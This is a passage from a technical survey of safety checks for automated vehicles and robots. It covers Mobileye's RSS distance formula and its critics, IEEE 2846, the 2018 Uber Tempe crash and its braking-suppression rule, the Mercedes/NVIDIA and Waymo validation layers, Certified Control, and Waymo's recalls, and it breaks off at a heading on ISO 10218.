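Researchers outside Mobileye often use RSS to assess other systems. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), for example, applies it to driving software that runs on computers outside the car. Response time matters a great deal there, and in the worked example an extra tenth of a second adds almost 4 m to the gap.

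*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical situations in simulation, also starts from RSS but describes its distance formulas as intentionally conservative. They class some situations as dangerous even though a car could still physically escape. That caution is useful in a deployed car but unhelpful when searching for the boundary between difficult and impossible situations, so *ScenePilot* replaces the formulas with a version based on physical limits.

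*SafeCast* (2025), which forecasts vehicle motion, reduces the caution in another way, by estimating the limits on acceleration and braking from recorded traffic. This suits forecasting but would be risky in a checker, because ordinary traffic contains few emergency stops. If the estimated braking limit for cars ahead were 5 m/s², the gap in the example would shrink from 43 m to 28 m. A stop at 8 m/s² could then end in a collision at about 11 m/s.

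None of this work measures what share of a planner's dangerous outputs RSS would stop. The nearest comparison tests a simpler rule. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) evaluated monitors on four end-to-end models, which turn sensor data into a driving plan in one network. One monitor was a hand-written check of each plan against the model's own predictions. Two others were small learned monitors that used the model's internal signals as input. For most of the models, the simpler learned monitor was better than the hand-written check at ranking risky plans above safe ones. The two did not differ significantly in average precision, which puts more weight on whether alarms are correct.

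The same study let the learned monitors trigger the brakes in simulated scenarios chosen to be dangerous. The collision rate of one model, UniAD, fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with the better monitor and to 26.5% with the other. The better monitor prevented just over 60% of the collisions. A well-chosen distance rule might do better or worse. Like RSS, the hand-written check cannot compare the plan with a car that the perception system has missed.

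### Hills, ice and curves

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the following-distance formula in detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. They confirmed the formula for common situations but found several ways real-world conditions can break its guarantee. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the research and employed Weast.

One is that the formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but they can collide earlier. Suppose both are travelling at 20 m/s, and this time the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². The rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. However, the rear car closes in by 0.9 m during the response time and by another 1.5 m before its harder braking makes it the slower car, so it needs a gap of at least 2.4 m. The original proof excludes this case by assuming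 that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover it.

The other problems concern the braking values. A 10% downhill slope reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which raises the gap in the main example from 43 m to about 59 m. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to hold the car on its curve, leaving less for braking. Friction also varies over short distances. On a snowy road, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

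Koopman and colleagues calculated how much these differences can change the gap. With both cars at 25 m/s and a response time of 0.5 s, the required gap was 40.5 m if the rear car brakes at 0.6 g or more and the front car at up to 1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²). The gap was 727 m for a rear car on ice behind a car with excellent grip, and 1.4 m at the other extreme. Always allowing for the worst case would make a car useless on a dry summer road, but assuming dry asphalt all year would be dangerous in winter.

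Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car operates into many small regions, called micro operational design domains. One might be flat, dry motorway and another a steep road with patches of ice. Engineers prove a safe distance for each region separately, and the car selects the region from evidence such as temperature, maps and recent rain. The proof then holds provided the car has selected the right region. Koopman and colleagues accept that this moves the uncertainty without removing it. They prefer it to feeding probabilities through the formula because that would lose much of the benefit of a proof.

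Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already allowed for different parameters on wet, icy or snowy roads. But a car has to detect those conditions before it can change its parameters, so the distance rule depends on perception of the road surface as well as of other cars.

### When the car measures the wrong speed

The last row of the table of changes shows how a perception error can make the rule accept an unsafe gap. If the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s but the perception system reports 20 m/s, the checker calculates a minimum gap of 43 m and accepts a gap of that size. The true minimum is 54 m, because a slower front car stops in a shorter distance and leaves the rear car less room to brake. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds as the formula assumes, they collide at a little over 9 m/s, or about 34 km/h.

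If the rear car actually brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in time. Cautious assumptions about braking therefore absorb some errors in measured speed, although nobody chose them for that purpose. An engineer who raises b to shorten the gap also removes this margin. Errors in the other direction cause false alarms. If the perception system reports 15 m/s for a car travelling at 20 m/s, the checker requires 11 m more than necessary and may brake for no reason.

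Mobileye addresses such problems by assessing perception and planning separately. In describing its safety methodology, Mobileye argues that perception errors are matters of fact, because there either is a car ahead or there isn't, and engineers can count how often the system gets it wrong. Whether a car should have yielded at a junction is a matter of judgement, so society has to define acceptable risk first, and RSS is a way to write that definition down. Mobileye therefore aims for a very long average time between perception failures and for zero accidents caused by planning.

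The separation lets engineers test perception on stored data instead of driving the miles again after each change, because what the sensors record depends little on what the planner does. Mobileye also uses two perception subsystems, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and multiplies their failure rates. If each has a 1 in 30,000 chance of missing a critical object in a given hour, both miss it in about one hour in a billion. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could therefore hope to validate that rate with only about 100,000 hours of data.

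The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If 1% of the cameras' misses happen in conditions that also defeat the radar and lidar, such as very heavy spray, the joint rate rises to one in 3 million hours, about 300 times worse. Separate sensors make common failures less likely, but testers would need far more than 100,000 hours to measure how rare they are.

Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. The wrong speed in the example leads to a crash only if the car ahead brakes hard, so it need not count as a perception error. It doesn't count as a planning error either, because the planner kept the distance that RSS required for the speed it received. The goal of zero accidents caused by planning is attainable partly because it excludes such accidents.

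### From a company's model to IEEE 2846

Mobileye offered RSS to the rest of the industry as a basis for agreement. When IEEE began work on a standard for automated vehicle decision-making, it used RSS as the starting point and put Weast in charge of the working group, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. The China ITS Industry Alliance had meanwhile based its own standard on RSS.

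IEEE published its standard, IEEE 2846, in 2022. It is considerably more general than RSS and doesn't require the use of its formula. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to cover in a set of common situations. For following another car, the model must include an assumed upper limit on how hard that car can brake, which is B in the formula, but the standard doesn't specify a value. In *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles*, an interview with IEEE's standards arm, Weast said that regulators should choose such values, much as they choose speed limits. The influence of RSS is clearest in the standard's list of features common to safety models, which includes defining a hazardous situation and proper responses.

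The IEEE 2846 working group's scope statement, on IEEE's *WG* page, excludes errors of perception and prediction and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A manufacturer can therefore follow the standard in full and still build a car that misjudges speed.

Mobileye's role in the group has shrunk. Weast stepped down in 2022, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's status report for May 2026 lists eight companies as active voting members, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox, but not Mobileye or Intel (IEEE, 2026). In the same report, IEEE announced an amendment that adds situations and types of road user.

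Mobileye still uses RSS. Its self-driving system, Mobileye Drive, combines RSS with a planner, according to Highways News' *Mobileye kicks off AV pilot in Germany*. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD, a robotaxi based on an electric van, also has an RSS-based driving policy, according to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. In its announcements, Mobileye also names RSS among the technologies behind its driver-assistance products, but doesn't explain what RSS does in each.

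In March 2026 the German certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4, at which a car drives itself within set conditions with no person ready to take over. Mobileye (2026) presents this as independent validation of its approach. The recommendation concerns how the company manages safety and doesn't measure how many dangerous plans RSS has stopped. Driverless service could eventually provide some evidence of that. Volkswagen and Mobileye were testing about 100 ID. Buzz robotaxis and planned to remove the safety drivers in the US in the second half of 2026, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*. But in mid-2026 no commercial robotaxi service anywhere was running driverless on Mobileye's system, though that might change in 2027, according to *Mobileye Sure Doesn't Lack Confidence, But Can It Deliver L4?*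 in the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy.

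## Uber's test car in Tempe: a rule that delayed braking

RSS requires a car to respond promptly once a gap becomes too short. By contrast, a hand-written rule in Uber's self-driving test cars in early 2018 delayed very hard or sudden braking for one second, even when the software predicted a collision that only such braking could prevent. The delay was there in case the prediction was wrong. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

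The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with lidar, radar, cameras and its own driving software. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

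### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (the *tracking history*) and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and assumed they would stay where they were.

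| Time before impact | Car's speed | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | other | stationary |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 72 km/h | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | bicycle | stationary |
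| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | bicycle | in the car's lane; the software predicts a collision |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | bicycle | in the car's lane; an alert sounds |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | | the operator takes the steering wheel |

The radar first detected the woman when she was about 107 m away, and the sensors tracked her until the impact. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. With only one position, it couldn't tell which way she was moving, so it predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the car's path. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or bicycle would, which was also outside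 the car's path.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Uber's operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

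Classifiers of this kind are usually neural networks, and unstable classification at night is a common failure for them. The rules about goals and history made the failure much worse. A simpler program that ignored classes and extended the line through her last few positions would probably have predicted the crossing sooner.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The car had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so 4.4 seconds had already passed.

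### One second without hard braking

Uber's rule, called *action suppression*, applied if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or deceleration to change faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed the planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert them when the suppression began.

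When the second ended, the software had two options:

- If braking within both limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The first option was almost useless in a real emergency. If avoiding a collision already requires braking at more than 7 m/s², it requires far harder braking a second later, unless the other road user has moved out of the way. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when suppression began, so stopping in time required roughly v² / 2d = 19.3² / 44.6, or 8.4 m/s². One second later the car was about 3.6 m away, and stopping required around 46 m/s², five times what the tyres could deliver. The one-second delay therefore tended to prevent hard braking in a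 real emergency, even after it ended.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little in Tempe. Avoiding the collision already required braking at more than 7 m/s² when the delay began, so the software would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. To reduce the impact speed substantially, Uber also had to let the car brake hard when it couldn't avoid a collision. With both changes, but with braking still limited to building up at 5 m/s³, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 50 km/h instead of 63. Braking would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. These are rough estimates, and they don't account for the chance that a slower car would have given her time to get clear.

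The car relied on its operator to step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

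Uber had weakened this fallback about five months earlier, when it cut the operators in each car from two to one. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving, and people are very poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Uber filmed her but seldom reviewed the recordings.

### Volvo's brakes were switched off

The XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but both switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake controller could not prioritize one system over the other if both sent it commands.

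Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the crash, changing the woman's walking speed and angle. In each, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked automatically 1.4 seconds before impact, and the driver did not respond. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

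In that simulation, Volvo's system began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software predicted the collision. Most of its advantage came from braking immediately and hard, whereas Uber's car did not act on its prediction.

The simulation favoured Volvo by assuming perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 70 km/h, roughly the highest speed at which the system was designed to work for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

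### Needless braking also hurts people

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because its unfinished software might detect hazards that weren't there and make the car brake violently. That was a reasonable worry. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car in 25 of them. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed hard braking, and some drivers may have failed to notice a car waiting at a light.

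Later investigations provide better evidence. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed an investigation of General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, covered 7,632 hard-braking events. These include justified braking, so they don't give a false-alarm rate. The agency found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. According to Insurance Journal (2024), Cruise recalled the software in all of its nearly 1,200 cars but disagreed that a recall was necessary.

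The robotaxi company Zoox had a similar problem. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) attributes four collisions, three of which involved injuries, partly to hard braking by Zoox cars. Zoox reported that its software may have wrongly anticipated collisions. The recall notice (NHTSA, 2025) gives the example of a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind, when unnecessary braking is especially dangerous.

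Unexpected braking is sometimes less harmful. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of 695,000 Teslas over complaints of sudden slowing because the demonstrated hazard was low.

Whether to brake at once therefore depends on how many alarms are real and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that one in 500 needless emergency stops causes a rear-end crash, and that half of immediate stops for real hazards prevent a crash ten times as harmful. If a rear-end crash counts as one unit of harm, immediate braking on average prevents 5 units per real alarm and causes 0.002 units per false one. It is then the better policy unless false alarms outnumber real ones by more than 2,500 to one.

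Those numbers are invented, but an immature system on public roads might well have produced such a ratio, since real emergencies are rare. Uber also expected its operators to handle the real emergencies, which made the delay seem even less harmful. NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development. But it objected that Uber combined the delay with a policy of not braking for unavoidable crashes, and had removed other layers of protection.

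Action suppression was a plausibility check applied to an alarm instead of a steering angle. When such a check wrongly rejects an alarm, or accepts it too late, the car loses some of its protection against a crash. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Suppressing a false alarm on those drives made the ride smoother and perhaps prevented a rear-end crash, so engineers could see the benefit within weeks. The harm appeared only when a real emergency coincided with an inattentive operator. To measure it beforehand, Uber would have had to stage emergencies on a test track or in simulation, with nobody ready to take over.

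A doubtful alarm can also trigger a response between no braking and full braking. The car could have warned the operator as soon as suppression began and braked moderately while it checked the alarm. One second of braking at 3 m/s² reduces speed by about 11 km/h and is much less likely to surprise the driver behind than an emergency stop.

### What Uber and the Board did next

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. Before resuming, it shortened the action suppression delay, tested the effect, and then removed action suppression. The car now braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe, and braking could build up four times as fast. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

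Other changes dealt with the late prediction. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When Uber replayed the Tempe sensor data in simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, began to brake more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the crash. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some of its changes before the crash.

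Uber told NTSB that false alarms had not increased without action suppression. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber was by then testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 m to stop from that speed, compared with 29 m from 45 mph. At the lower speed, the software can therefore wait until a hazard is much closer before it has to decide, and closer objects are usually easier to identify. Uber had not tested whether the same software could do without the delay at Tempe speeds.

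None of the Board's six recommendations concerns braking rules. It asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads, and to evaluate those reports. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building a formal safety management system. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists the recommendation to the association as closed in 2020 and the one to Uber as closed in 2024, by which time another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit. The page does not mark the recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona as closed.

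## Mercedes-Benz and Waymo: checks beside learned planners

Volvo's emergency braking was off in the Tempe crash, so no other software in the car could override Uber's. Two newer commercial designs add a second system to check the first. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses driving software from the US chipmaker NVIDIA, a conventional driving program runs beside an end-to-end model. In the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, a validation layer checks every path that the learned planner proposes. Both companies describe these checks only in outline.

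### Two driving plans in the CLA

Mercedes's MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO steers, brakes, turns and changes lanes along a navigation route, including in city traffic, while the driver supervises. When NVIDIA announced its part of the system in January 2026, it described an end-to-end "stack" (the whole chain of programs between the sensors and the controls) for core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" for redundancy and guardrails.

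A diagram in NVIDIA's brief on Halos, its safety system for vehicles, shows most clearly how the conventional stack and the end-to-end model fit together (NVIDIA, 2025). In the conventional stack, perception finds the road and the objects on it, prediction estimates where the objects will go, and planning chooses a path. The end-to-end model produces its own plan. After a stage labelled "safety guardrails", the controls receive either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. The labels suggest that the network normally drives and that the conventional stack supplies the fallback when the guardrails reject the network's plan. If so, the design resembles Simplex in having a complete second controller, whereas openpilot's panda can only block a command.

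NVIDIA has not published the test for choosing between the plans, and a good test is hard to write. Suppose the network plans to pass a parked van by crossing the centre line, and the conventional stack plans to wait behind it. Both plans may be safe. If the car always followed the more cautious plan, it would lose much of what the network adds. If the guardrails intervened only when they predicted a collision, they would allow other illegal or reckless manoeuvres.

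In a June 2026 post about robotaxis, NVIDIA described the guardrails in Halos as "deterministic, rule-based functions" and named world model perception, automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. A trained network can do that too, so a program can be deterministic without a person having written its rules. "Rule-based" is a stronger claim and fits emergency braking well, since an engineer can write a rule such as "brake if a collision is less than a second away". It is an odd term for perception, because software that recognises cars and pedestrians in camera images nearly always relies on neural networks. The rules are probably hand-written, with many of the facts they use coming from learned components.

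Of the functions on that list, only emergency braking normally acts on the car. The warnings help a driver in a CLA, but in a robotaxi they have no effect unless other software responds to them.

The US launch has slipped. In January, NVIDIA expected it by the end of 2026, according to *Nvidia Drive AV software to support L2 driver assistance* (James, 2026). Mercedes-Benz's page *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, updated in November, gives the first half of 2027 for both the US and Germany. Earlier in the year, CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany* reported that a limited US version was already on sale for the CLA at $1,950. If both accounts are right, American drivers have had only a reduced version. Chinese customers have the full system, but Mercedes developed the Chinese version with Momenta, so their experience is not evidence about NVIDIA's guardrails.

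### Is Waymo's validation layer rule-based?

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* said that a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies the trajectories (paths and the car's speed along them) from its generative model, but did not explain how. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called the layer "a separate, AI-based safety system". The system uses techniques including reinforcement learning to test every trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws", and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

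The two accounts don't contradict each other, since the first left the method open. But the second makes "rule-based" a doubtful label for the layer as a whole. How well the label fits depends on the kind of test:

- **Physical limits** need little besides the trajectory. A path that follows a bend of 50 m radius at 15 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of 4.5 m/s², and a few lines of code can compare that with a limit.
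- **Traffic laws** are often easy to write down and hard to apply. "Stay put while a school bus has its stop arm out" is one line of code, but the program has to recognise the bus and the arm first.
- **Collision risk** depends on what other people will do, so the layer needs a forecast as well as the positions of everything nearby.

A network could supply the facts for hand-written rules, or it could judge the whole trajectory. Waymo doesn't say how it divides the work between networks and rules. A network that judges trajectories is harder to verify than a simple checker but may cover more cases. In the comparison of monitors for end-to-end models described earlier, a small learned monitor was mostly better than a hand-written check at ranking risky plans. Engineers need to measure how well the learned part of a checker performs, whereas a proof might be enough for a short rule.

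Waymo vice-president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that the company has the layer because pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). That may well be true, but several of Waymo's competitors sell such systems, and Waymo published no test results with the claim.

### What the planner and the checker share

Waymo also calls the layer "independent", but its December post gives some reason to doubt that. According to the post, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectories, also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The decoder takes input from one part of Waymo's model that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and from another, a vision-language model, that interprets unusual scenes from camera images.

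The planner and the checker therefore share sensors, at least some perception and at least some training. If the model fails to detect a row of cones, it may plan a path between them and also produce signals that show nothing wrong with the path. The checker can still catch a trajectory that would hit something the model did detect. The checker may also have inputs that Waymo hasn't described.

The two stacks in the CLA look more separate because the conventional one has its own perception stage, but Mercedes-Benz lists one set of sensors (ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors) and one high-performance computer that processes their data. Glare that blinds a camera can affect both stacks. NVIDIA doesn't say whether the stacks share training data. If they do, both could make errors on a kind of vehicle that rarely appears in that data, even though their networks are different.

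Shared perception puts a ceiling on hazard coverage. Suppose a checker stops 99% of the dangerous plans that come from bad decisions, but none of those that come from a perception error it shares with the planner. If a share s of all dangerous plans comes from shared errors, then

hazard coverage = 99% × (1 − s).

Coverage is about 89% when s is 10% and just under 50% when s is 50%. In the second case, writing better rules to raise 99% to 99.9% would add less than half a percentage point to coverage, while a second source of perception could add far more.

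### Certified Control: making the planner show its evidence

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that the obvious remedy, giving the checker its own perception, would not work. The paper seeks a monitor that is simple enough to verify, raises few false alarms and prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions, and argues that a conventional monitor can't do all three. A monitor that uses the car's full perception, as Mobileye's distance formula does, is too complex to verify, while one that uses something simpler makes mistakes. For example, a crude lidar monitor that brakes only when 10% of the laser reflections are too close can miss a motorcycle, but with a much lower threshold it would brake for snowflakes.

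Their alternative requires the planner to give the monitor a *certificate*, which contains the proposed action and selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the planner can choose among them but can't invent or alter any. As in Sha's sorting example, the monitor's task of checking the certificate is much simpler than the planner's task of producing it.

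To continue straight ahead, the planner submits a grid of lidar points, and the monitor makes three checks:

1. Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
2. The points extend across the full width of the lane and the full height of the area to be cleared.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than set limits.

Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. Suppose the limits allow gaps of 10 cm horizontally and 30 cm vertically. Any object larger than that in both directions would block at least one beam, which would then return a point too close to pass the first check. The planner can leave out reflections from snowflakes, because the remaining points are still dense enough. If it wrongly leaves out a fallen branch, it creates a hole in the grid and the third check fails.

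Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti when there was enough space ahead. When they deliberately made the planner filter out the cables, the monitor rejected the certificate. They also proved by hand that the monitor's code met its specification, and used a theorem prover to check the geometric argument for rows of up to 100 points.

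The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the part of the planner that filtered the lidar data and built the certificate. All but 98 of those 2,162 lines came from two general-purpose libraries, which makes the ratio less impressive. Still, mistakes in code outside the monitor don't undermine the proof, and the gap would be far larger for a planner with neural networks.

The experiments were demonstrations, and Jackson and colleagues report no hazard coverage or false-alarm rate. They had not yet added the cryptographic signatures to the car, although in a timing test they could sign and verify 100 points in just over a millisecond. They acknowledge that the lidar certificate treats a paper bag like a rock of the same size, and that a tall, thin pole can fit between the lidar points. They also note that a bug in the planner can produce a bad certificate on a clear road, and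 that the resulting stop may be dangerous.

Certified Control would also be hard to fit to either commercial design. It assumes a planner that can justify its actions with evidence, which a pure end-to-end model does not normally do. Mercedes' list of sensors for the CLA includes no lidar, and the camera-based certificates that Jackson and colleagues sketched for lane markings were not yet verified. Waymo's cars have lidar, but a lidar certificate shows only that the road ahead is physically clear, so an empty lane that the authorities have closed would pass the check.

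### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's cars have driven into closed lanes repeatedly. The company reports such problems to NHTSA as recalls. Since it owns the cars, a recall usually means new software or new limits on where they may drive. In 2025 it recalled more than 1,200 cars after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, according to the Miami Herald. Four later recalls concern decisions that a check against traffic law or physical danger might have stopped:

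| Recall decision | Vehicles | What some of the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | drove on while school buses still had red lights flashing or stop arms out | software update |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | no driving where and when the flood risk is high |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | entered freeway construction zones at speed | freeway restrictions, then a software update |
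| November 2026 | 4,488 | entered closed freeway lanes | no freeway driving |

In the first of these, the cars were stopping or had already stopped for the school bus, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted. The software is designed to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. After Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, it sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstruction and moved it off. In one case that NHTSA described, a car with nobody at the wheel stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, near children who were getting off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its update made the software prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

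It is unclear how well that update worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the update, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents behind the review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

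The flood recall also involved a detected hazard. On a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, an empty car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) leaves the field for the cause blank.

Perception failed in at least some of the construction-zone events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says that in the May events the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

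Waymo updated its whole fleet in June to improve both recognition and priorities. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo still had no permanent remedy at the end of November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

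The filings on school buses, floods and construction zones don't mention the validation layer. It may have had no rule for these situations, or it may have had a rule but received wrong information. Either way, the cars carried out the plans. The school-bus and flood cases raise particular doubts about the design. The software had detected the hazard, so the failures can't be fully explained by the planner and the validation layer both missing it. A separate check of the decision should be most useful in such cases. The closed-lane entries of October and November also came after Waymo had described a layer that tests every trajectory against traffic law.

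Waymo fell back on much cruder rules about where its cars may go to deal with floods and closed lanes. A ban on freeway driving is easy to verify and prevents every entry into a closed freeway lane, but it greatly reduces availability because it also rules out every ordinary freeway trip.

### No published intervention rates

Neither NVIDIA nor Waymo has published how often its checker intervenes, what share of dangerous plans it stops or how many of its interventions are unnecessary. NVIDIA's brief on Halos cites more than 22,000 "platform safety monitors", two million automated tests a day and an ASIL D certificate for the operating system. These figures reflect the effort that went into the platform and can't be used to calculate what share of hazards it covers.

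Waymo has much better evidence about the car as a whole. In December 2025 it reported less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. But this record doesn't show how much the checker contributes. The same record could come from a planner that makes 1,000 dangerous plans in a given distance and a checker that stops 999 of them, or from a planner that makes one and a checker that stops none. The recalls don't show the checker's contribution either, because they include only some of the dangerous plans that got through and none that the checker stopped.

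Waymo could estimate the coverage by running the same simulated drives with the layer on and off. It already has a simulator in which other traffic reacts to the car, and a program called the Critic that looks for bad driving. Both are built on the same foundation model as the planner, though, and could share its blind spots. To find those blind spots, Waymo would also need road recordings in which people had marked the hazards.

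## Robots near people: limits on speed, force and distance

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop without creating a new danger, so it is easier to check than a robotaxi. In a typical installation, a scanner measures how close people are, and a safety controller slows or stops the arm when someone comes too near. The controller needs no information about the task, so it can stay the same when a neural network replaces programmed movements.

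That network is now often a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs movements. A VLA can attempt tasks that nobody programmed, so nobody has reviewed its movements in advance.

### Force and distance under ISO 10218

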